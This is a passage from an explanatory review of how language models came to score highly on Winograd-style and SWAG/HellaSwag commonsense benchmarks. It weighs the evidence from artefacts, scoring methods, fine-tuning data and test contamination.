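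Fine-tuning on DPR also improved other models. A smaller version of BERT rose from 56.4% to 62.3%, and GPT, the forerunner of GPT-2, rose from 55.3% to 67.4%. The word "robust" in the paper's title refers to this consistency, which was surprising because Juri Opitz and Anette Frank had trained a different kind of system on DPR in 2018 without much improvement on the Winograd sentences.

### A better model and a larger practice set

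The next gain was small. In *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning*, He, Liu and colleagues (2019) also fine-tuned BERT on DPR, but they scored each candidate by averaging its probability in the pronoun's place with a measure of how well BERT's internal representation of the candidate matched that of the pronoun. The combination scored 75.1%, compared with 72.6% for the probability alone and 72.3% for the match alone. Their test set had 285 sentences instead of 273, so the 75.1% is not strictly comparable with the other results in this section.

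Four months later, Sakaguchi and colleagues reported scores of 83.1% and 90.1%, both from RoBERTa. According to *RoBERTa* (2019), this model has the same architecture as the larger version of BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on about 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 13 for BERT.

Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa on DPR and another on WinoGrande, their own collection of about 44,000 problems that paid online workers had written in the style of Winograd schemas. The DPR copy scored 83.1% and the WinoGrande copy scored 90.1%, a difference of 19 sentences. Both copies started as the same model, so the difference must come from the training data or from chance. The comparison does not show which property of the data mattered, because WinoGrande had about 22 times as many training problems as DPR, as well as different writers and stricter checks.

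Put next to the earlier BERT results, these scores give a rough idea of what each change contributed:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 61.9% | |
| BERT | DPR | 71.4% | 9.5 points |
| RoBERTa | DPR | 83.1% | 11.7 points |
| RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

By this count, fine-tuning data accounts for 16.5 of the 28.2 points and the better model for the rest. This split is approximate, because it would probably differ if the changes were made in another order and the comparison has no score for RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The step from BERT to RoBERTa also included two other changes. Sakaguchi and colleagues had RoBERTa judge whole sentences instead of filling in a blank, and they trained it on all of DPR, including the part Kocijan and colleagues had set aside.

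The WinoGrande paper does not mention removing the six DPR sentences that nearly repeat test sentences. Those six are 2.2% of the test, so without them RoBERTa's score with DPR might have been as low as about 81%. A lower score would slightly reduce the gain from the better model and increase the gain from WinoGrande.

WinoGrande's advantage over DPR was much smaller on other tests. On 80 pronoun problems from the 2016 contest material, RoBERTa scored 87.5% after training on WinoGrande and 86.3% after training on DPR, a difference of one problem. On KnowRef, which has about 1,300 pronoun problems taken from web text, the scores were 85.6% and 84.2%. If WinoGrande had mainly taught the model more about the world, we would expect a larger gain on these tests too. The results fit better with the model having learned the particular form of the Winograd schemas, although a one-problem difference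 on such a small test is weak evidence.

Sakaguchi and colleagues call the 90.1% a zero-shot result because the model had not trained on the Winograd sentences themselves. But it had trained on about 42,000 problems of the same type, so the result was not zero-shot in the stricter sense of the term.

A score of 90.1% means 246 correct answers, the fewest that would pass the 90% threshold the organisers had set for their 2016 contest. That contest used different questions, however. People still did better, scoring 92.1% in Bender's study and 96.5% in Sakaguchi and colleagues' test of online workers.

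### The version that no model could solve

Many developers met the schemas in a different form, as one of nine tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted each GLUE task to be a question about one sentence or a pair of sentences, so they replaced the pronoun with a candidate and asked whether the new sentence follows from the original. For example, given the sentence about the councilmen who feared violence, a program has to say whether it follows that the demonstrators feared violence. This kind of question is called entailment, and the task is called WNLI, for Winograd Natural Language Inference.

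The answer was "no" for 65.1% of the 146 test items, and none of the models that Wang and colleagues tried scored higher than a program that always answered "no". The training set had only 634 examples. The development set, which teams use to check their models before the final test, repeated some of the training statements with the opposite answers, so a model that had memorised the training examples got those items wrong.

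Many teams submitted "no" for every item. BERT's developers left the task out and called it "problematic". According to *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), researchers in several other papers excused their poor results by suggesting that the task was broken. Yet people scored about 96%, one of the highest human scores on any GLUE task, so the items made sense.

In the entailment format, the model sees one candidate at a time and isn't told which pronoun it replaced or what the alternatives are. Kocijan et al. recovered this information by undoing the conversion to that format. In an example of the procedure from He et al., a cookstove is warming a kitchen and the lamplight makes "it" seem even warmer. The model must judge the statement that the lamplight made the cookstove seem even warmer. Comparing this with the original sentence shows that "the cookstove" has replaced "it". The program then collects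 the other nouns, "kitchen" and "lamplight", as rival candidates and ranks all three. It answers "yes" only if the cookstove ranks first. The correct referent is the kitchen, so the answer should be "no".

Recasting the items was not enough by itself. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 65.8% on the recast test, one more correct answer than a program that always answers "no". It scored 71.9% after training on DPR and 74.7% after training on both MaskedWiki and DPR. On this test, training on MaskedWiki alone also raised BERT's score, to 71.2%, but the test has only 146 items, so the gain was eight correct answers.

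Other teams then adopted the method. Pengcheng He and colleagues reached 83.6% with a single hybrid model and 89.0% by taking a majority vote over six versions of it. RoBERTa also reached 89.0% in July 2019, by combining several models. Its developers trained on the recast examples supplied with the task instead of DPR sentences. Many of those examples come from the published Winograd schemas, while the test items came from an unpublished collection.

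Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, tested how much of this rise came from the format of the task rather than better reasoning. They used the version in SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, where a program decides whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun phrase. The official BERT baseline had scored 64% on this version and RoBERTa 89%, but BERT judged one candidate at a time, while RoBERTa ranked all the candidates as fillers for a blank.

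Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa 60 times in each of six formats, varying the training settings and random starting points. Switching from judging one candidate to ranking the candidates as fillers raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the validation set by 21.1 points and BERT's by 10.5. The formats' best runs differed much less. When they combined the five best models for each format, RoBERTa scored 80% on the test set by judging one candidate and 86% by ranking. RoBERTa's success with the single-candidate format depended heavily on finding good settings, but ranking worked fairly reliably.

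RoBERTa scored 80% in roughly the same format in which BERT had scored 64%, which suggests that the better model, with careful tuning, mattered a good deal. But some of the rise came from how the researchers posed the question. Liu and colleagues point out that extracting the rival candidates with a separate program yields large gains without making the model much better at reasoning. They recommend that benchmark designers either supply the candidates or forbid their use, so that teams' scores are comparable.

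SuperGLUE's designers kept the schemas because they expected the remaining gap between machines and people to be hard to close. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that the best machine score on WNLI at the time was 90.4%. By October 2020, Google's T5, another pretrained transformer, had reached 94% on the SuperGLUE version.

### GPT-3 and the role of scale

GPT-3 got close to 90% without fine-tuning on related data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports 88.3% on the original Winograd sentences with no worked examples in the prompt (241 correct answers), 89.7% with one example (245) and 88.6% with several (242), so the examples made almost no difference. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa got between one and five more sentences right than GPT-3, far too few to show which system was better.

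GPT-3 differed from GPT-2, which had scored 70.7% without fine-tuning, mainly in scale. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and its developers had pretrained it on much more text. Fine-tuning on related data had brought RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters, to roughly the score that a model without such fine-tuning needed about 500 times as many parameters to reach. In their 2022 history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues describe suitable fine-tuning as the most efficient way to improve performance, though not the only one.

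GPT-3's result is weaker evidence that related data are unnecessary than it first appears. Its developers found some of the Winograd schemas in the pretraining text and reported that this had only a small effect on the score. But a corpus of that size may also contain much material that resembles the test without copying it. GPT-3 could learn from such material even though nobody had selected it the way Trinh and Le selected STORIES.

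Results on other versions of the task also suggest that scale had not removed the need for task-specific training. On WinoGrande, GPT-3 scored 70.2% without examples and 77.7% with several, while the far smaller RoBERTa scored 79.1% after fine-tuning on WinoGrande's own training set. GPT-3 also did badly on WNLI in its original entailment format. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that it scored 57.7% with a few worked examples, on a set of items where always giving the most common answer would score 56.3%. The later GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.9%, but that improvement is hard to interpret because the model may have been trained on examples of the task.

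By 2020 WinoGrande was replacing the 273 sentences as the main test. Most papers published after its release reported results only on this larger dataset, although Kocijan and colleagues considered some of the smaller datasets better in quality. Developers of later language models did the same, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5% on WinoGrande.

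## Controlled tests of what the Winograd scores measured

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups altered the Winograd sentences or the scoring method to find out what the rising scores measured. They found that word association and lenient scoring explain part of the best scores, and that training on similar problems explains more. But GPT-3, without that training, scored almost as well as the best fine-tuned model, so these tests leave open what later models' scores measure.

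### Word association and swapped names

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) counted how many of the published Winograd sentences people can solve using word association alone. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, they showed three people only the clause with the pronoun and the two candidates for what it refers to. In one sentence, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to "get it repaired". People associate repairs with roofs more than with trees, so they can answer without the rest of the sentence. The team called a sentence associative if all three people saw a strong link to one candidate and none to the other. Of the 273 sentences, 37 (13.6%) were associative.

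In a later version of the paper, GPT-2 solved 34 of the 37 (91.9%) but only 65.7% of the other 236. If it had done no better on the 37 than on the rest, it would have had about ten fewer correct answers and an overall score of 65.7% instead of 69.2%. The associations that people could notice therefore added only three or four points.

The team also swapped the candidates. In "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although she saw that she was ...", the first "she" is Emma, and swapping the names makes it Janie. A program that uses the meaning of the sentence should change its answer. Three native speakers agreed that 131 of the sentences still made sense after a swap. Others did not, such as one about a man with broken ankles who walks with crutches.

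| System | Right before the swap | Right after | Changed its answer | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's 14 models combined | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 31% |
| GPT-2 | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 47% |
| Rule-based program with web search (expected values) | 58.8% | 58.8% | 90.1% | 54% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A program that changes its answer when the names are swapped is right both times or wrong both times, and one that keeps the same name is right exactly once, so the last column follows from the other three. The 14 models were right both times on 40 of the 131 sentences. Guessing would average about 33, so luck could explain the difference, but it could not explain GPT-2's 61. The rule-based program did at least as well as GPT-2 by this measure, though it scored 12 points lower on the full test. It ignores the names, so a swap affects it only when it finds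 no evidence and has to guess.

Trichelair and colleagues concluded that flaws in the test explained most of the recent gains and that a small part was genuine.

### Scoring in pairs

The schemas contain a similar check, because changing the special word changes the right answer. Researchers usually lost this check by scoring each sentence separately. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used pair scoring, which gives credit only when a program gets both sentences of a schema right and which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. The paper attributed the high Winograd scores to lax scoring, artefacts in the sentences, and commonsense knowledge that models pick up from the fine-tuning data.

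A program with accuracy *a* on single sentences has a pair score between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. For example, a program that gets 90% of the sentences right on 100 schemas, or 200 sentences, makes 20 mistakes. If the mistakes fall in 20 different schemas, the program gets both sentences right in the other 80, and its pair score is 80%. If they fall on both sentences of ten schemas, its pair score is 90%.

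The range is wider for weaker programs. A program that scores 60% on single sentences could score anywhere from 20% to 60% on pairs. Random guessing would average 25% on pairs. A program that ignores the special word would average 50% on single sentences but score zero on pairs.

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on 136 complete Winograd pairs. It got 244 of the 272 sentences right (89.7%), but got both sentences right in only 108 pairs (79.4%). Each of its 28 mistakes therefore fell in a different pair, which made its pair score as low as possible for that sentence accuracy.

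Mistakes scattered at random would have given almost the same result, about 80.5%, so the ten-point drop is not evidence of a shortcut. It shows that in 28 schemas changing the special word did not change the model's answer, and that in the other 108 the model chose correctly both times. The drop also doesn't put RoBERTa further below people, because human scores would fall as well. The adults who averaged 92.1% on single sentences would score between 84% and 92% on pairs.

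### Hiding part of the sentence

Pair scoring does not catch cues that give away both answers, such as associations of "repaired" with roofs and "removed" with trees. To look for such cues, Elazar and colleagues tested the fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentences with essential parts missing.

In one version they deleted the two candidates, which turned the trophy sentence into "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still received the trophy and the suitcase as answer options, but the text no longer showed which was supposed to go into which. A score well above chance would mean that the remaining words contained clues to the answer.

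| Pair scores of the fine-tuned RoBERTa | Winograd schemas | Without the associative sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 79.4% | 79.1% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 40.4% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9% | 25.0% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The Winograd sentences contained usable cues, some of which remained even after the researchers deleted the candidates and left out the associative sentences. WinoGrande had fewer cues. Yet leaving out the associative sentences lowered the score on whole sentences by only 0.3 points.

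A second experiment in the paper's appendix further weakens the case against the model. The researchers retrained RoBERTa with a different objective, in which it scored each candidate as a filler for a blank. This version scored 80.9% on whole pairs, slightly higher than the first. But it scored only 29.8% with the candidates deleted and 22.3% when given only the part with the pronoun, both close to chance. A model could therefore do just as well on the full test while relying much less on these cues.

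Some of the apparent artefacts may be the result of RoBERTa memorising the test. It solved both versions of the trophy schema with either part of the sentence missing, although no obvious word association reveals the answer. Elazar and colleagues found the trophy sentence on several websites, and two of those sites appear in an index of the web crawl that reportedly supplied RoBERTa's pretraining text.

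### Testing models without fine-tuning

The third proposed cause was leakage from the fine-tuning data. In one Winograd sentence that Elazar and colleagues use as an example, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. One of WinoGrande's training problems compares a steel property with a wooden one, and the task is to choose which was harder. A model trained on this problem may learn that steel is hard and use that fact on the test. Elazar and colleagues argue that no training set could teach the countless facts of this kind that people know. They think fine-tuning should teach a model the format of the task, and the knowledge should come from elsewhere.

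They therefore tested pretrained models zero-shot with a new form of question, which replaced the pronoun with the correct candidate and hid the special word. The model read "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too" followed by a blank, and chose between "large" and "small". In the other sentence of the pair, "the suitcase" replaced the pronoun. This format avoids comparing candidates of different lengths.

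| Pair scores without fine-tuning | Winograd schemas | Without the associative sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 23.9% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 47.8% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT (largest version) | 57.6% | 54.8% | 20.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models perform at chance without fine-tuning. This was true on WinoGrande but not on the Winograd schemas, where ALBERT, a Google model related to BERT, solved more than half of the pairs. Elazar's team preferred the WinoGrande result because the Winograd schemas contained more artefacts. However, ALBERT's score fell by less than three points without the associative sentences, so those sentences cannot account for it. Less visible cues or memorised sentences might.

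The WinoGrande result has other explanations too. RoBERTa's scores imply that it chose the same special word for both sentences in about 85% of the pairs. It probably preferred the more common word, much as Trinh and Le's models did under full scoring. Such a preference can hide knowledge, because the model might find "large" more probable after "the trophy" than after "the suitcase" and still choose "large" both times. Elazar and colleagues checked that their new form of question was not harder than the old one, but they used fine-tuned models, which could have learned to correct such a preference.

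WinoGrande's makers had also used RoBERTa to filter their data. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) describes this filtering as designed to reduce such models' accuracy to chance. A score near chance therefore partly reflects how the makers chose the items.

To see how much the training problems contributed, Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the models on increasingly large portions of WinoGrande. ALBERT's pair score on held-out problems rose from 17% with no examples to 53% with 2,000. Another 14,000 examples added only 11 points. RoBERTa scored 16% after 2,000 examples and needed 16,000 to reach 53%.

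Elazar and colleagues took the slow later progress as a sign that training data are a poor way to teach common sense. ALBERT's early jump suggests otherwise. Two thousand sentences can hardly contain the facts needed for hundreds of unrelated problems, so ALBERT had probably learned many of them in pretraining and needed practice in using them. The researchers mention this possibility but leave it open.

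GPT-3 answered 241 of the 273 questions correctly, which is stronger evidence that fine-tuning on Winograd-like problems was not essential. Even if its 32 mistakes all fell in different pairs, it solved both questions in 104 of the 136 pairs, or 76%, so its result stays above chance under pair scoring. It remains unclear how many of its answers came from artefacts or from copies of the test in its pretraining text.

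### Copies of the test in the training text

GPT-3's developers tried to remove test items from its pretraining text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes how they estimated the effect on its scores. They flagged every test item that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than 13 words, and then scored GPT-3 again on the remaining items.

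The search flagged 45% of the Winograd items. A manual check confirmed that 132 schemas were in the training text, though in a different format from the test. The score was 2.6% lower on the unflagged items.

With only about 150 unflagged sentences, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The check does rule out the possibility that GPT-3 could solve only sentences it had already read, but it is less reliable for detecting a small benefit from memorisation. The developers warn that the unflagged items might happen to be easier, which would hide such a benefit, and matching runs of 13 words misses reworded copies.

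Overlap with the pretraining text had little effect on scores on another pronoun test, KnowRef-60K. The 2020 overlap analysis used a search engine to find test items that resembled passages in that text. BERT scored 69.6% on those items and 67.4% on the others, while RoBERTa scored 76.1% and 76.8%. But both models were much smaller than GPT-3 and may have memorised less.

New items are a more direct remedy. *WinoWhat*, itself a set of paraphrased WinoGrande sentences, lists two collections from 2024. Zahraei and Emami used a language model to generate 3,026 new sentences in the Winograd format. Sun and Emami's EvoGrad uses people and ChatGPT to make small changes to existing sentences.

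### Asking for the reason

*WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) tested whether models could recognise why an answer is right, as they should be able to if they have the relevant knowledge. For each of the 273 sentences, five online workers explained why the pronoun referred to the correct candidate. For a sentence in which a fish ate a worm and "it" was hungry, one worker wrote that hungry creatures tend to eat.

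The researchers took wrong reasons from what workers had written for the other sentence of the pair and from what GPT-2 wrote when asked to finish the explanation. Five new workers then judged each reason. After discarding reasons on which the judges were divided, the researchers had 1,270 plausible and 1,595 implausible ones.

In WinoWhy, models judge whether the reasons given for Winograd answers are plausible. RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande answered 87.6% of the Winograd schemas correctly but scored 58.2% on judging the reasons, close to the 55.7% that a program would score by calling every reason implausible. The best model fine-tuned on WinoWhy reached 77.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on problems similar to the Winograd schemas had taught the models to answer them without the knowledge behind the answers.

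The researchers' scoring method may have contributed to the poor results. They joined the question and the reason into one text, computed its probability, and counted the reason as plausible if the probability passed a threshold. A sound reason can fall below the threshold if its wording is long or unusual.

The reasons were often bad as well. *WINOLOGIC* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites three that WinoWhy marks as correct explanations of why "it" is the trophy. The first, that the suitcase is too large, contradicts the answer. The second, that "it is a game", is irrelevant, and the third, that the trophy does not fit into the suitcase, repeats the question.

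They built a replacement by hand. For each schema, experts wrote the situation and the necessary knowledge as logical formulas. A theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given statements, confirmed that the correct answer followed from these formulas. The experts then translated the knowledge into English and made a false version that differed by a few words. For a sentence in which a father cannot lift his son because "he" is too weak, the true version is that a person who is not strong enough cannot lift another, and the false version is that a person who is "way too strong" cannot.

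The result was 562 statements, half of them true. Six students agreed with the intended labels 93.9% of the time on average, and the researchers kept the 518 statements on which at least five students agreed. None of the 14 models in the main comparison scored above 58%, and guessing would score 50%.

He and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers had overestimated the models' reasoning, but their own breakdown suggests a problem with the measurement. In their best method, a model had to assign a higher probability to the correct referent than to the wrong one when a true statement followed. The models did so only 52% of the time on average, although several of them solve 70% to 90% of the schemas without such help. Because the method often fails to elicit answers the models can give, it is poor evidence of the knowledge behind them.

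Both papers tested only BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019, using methods that rely on the models' output probabilities. Their results provide little evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026, which can write full explanations.

### The post-mortem and its four lessons

In their history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues accept that programs have largely defeated it. They write that the test was easy for people and easy to score but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning, and they draw four lessons.

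They first urge caution with proxies, tasks that stand in for a larger ability. The founders had assumed that a program able to solve the schemas would have a good deal of common sense and could act intelligently in general, but their arguments for these two assumptions were not good enough.

*Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) found that Winograd schemas are an unreliable measure even of how well models resolve pronouns. It tested language models on OntoNotes, a collection of ordinary texts in which annotators marked the expressions that refer to the same thing. The models did well on the schemas but relatively poorly on certain pronouns in OntoNotes that people consider easier. Combining a language model with a program trained specifically to resolve references worked better than either alone, which suggests that the two kinds of test draw on partly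 different abilities.

The next lesson is that a computer need not solve a task the way people do, though the founders had assumed it would. This limits what researchers can conclude from a program's failures as well as its successes. A program's failure to pick the explanation that people prefer does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

Their third lesson concerns coverage. Schemas were so hard to write that their writers could not choose a field of knowledge and then cover it, and the resulting set is uneven. Zhang and colleagues classify 88 of the 273 sentences as depending mainly on knowledge about events and only 20 on knowledge about quantities. Kocijan and colleagues add that the schemas leave out ethical questions and that all of them name the referent, unlike sentences such as "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", which doesn't say who "they" are.

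Later models proved unreliable at reasoning about other people's beliefs, which only one schema involves. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research in which models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, pass many standard tests of this ability but fail after simple changes to the questions.

Finally, Kocijan and colleagues see a tension between tests that are easy to score and tests that settle the question, which the explanation datasets illustrate. WinoWhy could be scored automatically because models classified ready-made reasons, but many of those reasons were poor. WinoLogic's reasons were better, but experts in logic had to write them. Neither dataset tests whether a model can produce an explanation itself.

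### How much of the verdict still holds

Kocijan and colleagues rely on *Back to Square One* for the claim that the successes may be largely artificial. But they write that its 2021 controls concerned models fine-tuned for the task, not the later ones that did well without such training. This is not quite accurate, since Elazar and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, though only small ones from the BERT family. The argument from leaked fine-tuning data does not apply in its original form to GPT-3 and its successors.

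One of the post-mortem's concerns also no longer applies to later models. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a fine-tuned model might be able to use the fact that small objects fit into large containers only to resolve pronouns. That was a reasonable concern about a version of RoBERTa that could only choose between two candidates. Current general-purpose models apply such facts in conversation, planning and programming without separate training for each.

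Their remarks that language models were often nonsensical or plainly wrong, and that there was little evidence of consistent commonsense reasoning, also described the systems of around 2022. They proposed harder tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or doing a new task explained in words, and today's best models routinely do both.

Their judgement of the test itself has held up better. The evidence that newer models have common sense comes mainly from their performance on other tasks, and a high Winograd score adds little to it. Models with good scores on standard tests also continued to fail in odd ways. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that language models had improved on the standard pronoun benchmarks but often failed to generalise as a person would when the conditions changed slightly.

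Such failures can shrink sharply when a model reasons before answering. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models follow the grammar of sentences with nested clauses or settle for a plausible guess. On the hardest questions about the most complex plausible sentences, Anthropic's Claude scored 18.0% when it answered directly and 58.8% when it could reason first. On implausible sentences, where guessing from plausibility doesn't help, its score rose from 15.6% to 60.8%. Claude still got about two in five questions wrong, but a control that measured only direct answers would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

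## SWAG and HellaSwag, tests filtered against the models of their day

Winograd schemas were so hard to write that the published collection never grew beyond a few hundred sentences. SWAG (2018) and its successor HellaSwag (2019) have tens of thousands of items because a language model wrote the wrong answers and another program selected the ones that were hardest to detect. People found the items easy, while the models of the time did badly. But BERT came within two points of the human score on SWAG two months after its release, and GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag in 2023. On both tests, models can find many of the right answers from the options alone.

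### How SWAG's makers wrote and filtered the endings

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) uses pairs of consecutive captions from YouTube clips and films. A program reads the first caption and the subject of the second, then chooses what happens next from four endings. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending, taken from the real second caption, is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one wrong ending, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

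Earlier datasets had shown that people who write wrong answers leave artefacts, such as a typical length or choice of words. Zellers and colleagues therefore had a small recurrent language model, trained on books and then on captions, write 1,023 endings for each item. These tended to be on topic but often made little physical sense. A machine leaves its own traces, however, so the team selected the least detectable endings by a method they called adversarial filtering:

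1. Give each item its real ending and nine machine-written ones from its pool.
2. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. Run the classifier on the second part. A machine-written ending is easy if the classifier rates the real one higher.
5. Replace two easy endings in each item with others from the pool that the classifier rates higher than the ones they replace.
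6. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the classifier rates the real ending at 0.7 and two of the machine-written endings at 0.2 and 0.9. The ending rated 0.2 is easy to rule out, so one from the pool rated 0.6 can replace it. The ending rated 0.9 already scores higher than the real one, so it stays. Because the split changes each time, the finished dataset should be hard for this kind of classifier whichever part it trains on.

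The method removes only the patterns that the classifier can detect. SWAG's classifier combined four simple models based on stylistic features, such as an ending's length, word choice and probability under a language model. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance during filtering. WinoGrande later used a related filter called AfLite.

Online workers then checked the results by reading the real ending among five machine-written ones, marking any gibberish and picking the two best endings. The real ending was among those two 73.7% of the time, and the team used it as the right answer only in those cases. The finished dataset had 113,000 items and cost about $23,000, or 20 cents per item.

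The best program in the original paper scored 59.2% using ELMo, a pretrained model that represents each word in its context. Five workers, voting by majority, scored 88% on 100 questions. But a program given only the endings reached about 43%, well above chance (25%). Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artefacts probably remained, and suggested filtering again as models improved.

### Why BERT did so well on SWAG

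SWAG came out in August 2018. In October, *BERT* (2018) reported 86.3% on SWAG's test set, above a single expert's 85.0% and below the workers' 88%. The workers' score is based on only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is unclear whether BERT was still below people. The New York Times ran a headline about a machine that could finish your sentence.

Trichelair and colleagues, whose swapped-name test exposed weaknesses in the Winograd results, also tested BERT on SWAG. BERT scored 80.9% on full items and 70.0% when given only the four endings, so it could achieve about four fifths of its lead over chance without the context.

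The makers of SWAG came to a similar result in a follow-up paper. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on several damaged versions of the dataset:

| What BERT saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole items | 86.7% |
| Whole items, with the words of each ending shuffled | More than about 77% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |
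| Chance level | 25% |

BERT scored higher with the context removed and the words in each ending shuffled than the ELMo-based model had scored on unaltered questions. Some difference in vocabulary must have distinguished the human endings from the machine-written ones.

To find the source, the team ran adversarial filtering again with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because even the best endings in the pool were recognisably artificial. When GPT wrote endings for the same kind of captions, accuracy fell below 30%. SWAG's main weakness was therefore the model that wrote its wrong endings, which stricter filtering alone could not have fixed.

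Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT was a "rapid surface learner" that learned patterns specific to one dataset during fine-tuning. BERT needed only 64 training examples to beat the ELMo program, but more than 16,000 to approach human performance. Needing that many examples fits their explanation, but it does not rule out that BERT also used the context. A model trained on whole items may rely less on clues in the endings than a model trained on endings alone, as one version of RoBERTa did on the Winograd sentences.

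### What HellaSwag changed

HellaSwag kept SWAG's format but used the strongest available models, GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Zellers and colleagues dropped the film captions, kept those from the YouTube clips and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. In the WikiHow items, a model is given up to three sentences of context and must choose the next two.

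*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces an item from the video captions. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In the three wrong endings, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy, or climbs into a bathtub with it.

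The endings had to be long enough for people to notice GPT's mistakes but short enough to keep those mistakes hard for BERT to detect. On the video captions, GPT's endings averaged 13 tokens and were often good enough to fool both people and BERT, and people at first scored only 60%. The two-sentence WikiHow endings averaged 41 tokens, which left about three times as much room for mistakes that people would notice. People scored 93.5% on them before any cleaning, and BERT about 41%. With three-sentence endings, BERT began to detect the mistakes too, and filtering could not bring its accuracy below about 50%.

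Workers then reviewed the items in several rounds, and the team replaced the machine-written endings that the workers found realistic. The team kept the 70,000 items on which people agreed most, 25,000 from the videos and 45,000 from WikiHow. The human baseline of 95.6% is the score of the majority vote of five workers on 400 of these questions. An ordinary person answering alone would probably score lower, because the baseline combines five answers and the questions had already been selected for agreement.

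On HellaSwag, BERT scored 47.3%, GPT 41.7% and the ELMo model 33.3%. BERT did best even though the team had selected incorrect endings that were hard for it to rule out. A copy of BERT fine-tuned on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so it had learned little from SWAG that was useful beyond that dataset.

The 48-point gap between BERT and people partly reflects the choice of filter. In another experiment, Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow endings with the smaller version of BERT, which has about a third as many parameters. The larger BERT then scored 63%, more than 20 points higher than on endings it had filtered itself. A dataset filtered against one model can be much easier for the next, even if the task is the same.

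Zellers and colleagues expected HellaSwag to last longer than SWAG. Extrapolating from existing models, they estimated that reaching human-level performance would take a billion GPU-hours of pretraining, or more than 100,000 years on one graphics processor, unless algorithms or hardware improved. If models solved the dataset anyway, they planned to use the newest models to build another in the same format. They would consider the task itself solved only when they could no longer build such a dataset.

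### From 47% to 95%

GPT-4 reached the human score about four years later. The scores below come from the original HellaSwag paper, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and Google's *Gemini* report (2023).

| System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned on HellaSwag | 47.3% |
| ALUM, the best earlier system with tuning for the test | Fine-tuned on HellaSwag | 85.6% |
| LLaMA | No fine-tuning | 84.2% |
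| GPT-3.5 | Ten worked examples | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | Ten worked examples | 95.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | Ten worked examples | 87.8% |
| Gemini Ultra, briefly trained on related web pages | One worked example | 96.0% |
| People | Majority of five | 95.6% |

The GPT-4 score is more trustworthy than most because OpenAI used a private set of questions whose answers had never been public. GPT-4 scored almost the same, 95.6%, on the public validation set, which OpenAI had masked out during training.

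The ten-point jump over GPT-3.5 and the earlier systems is harder to interpret. OpenAI scored GPT-4 by the letter it chose, while many evaluators score HellaSwag by the probability a model assigns to each option. The format can matter even for strong models. In a 2025 audit of HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 84% by probability and 92% when it wrote its choice, while OLMo 2 32B scored 87% and 86%. Some of GPT-4's lead over models like LLaMA could therefore come from the format.

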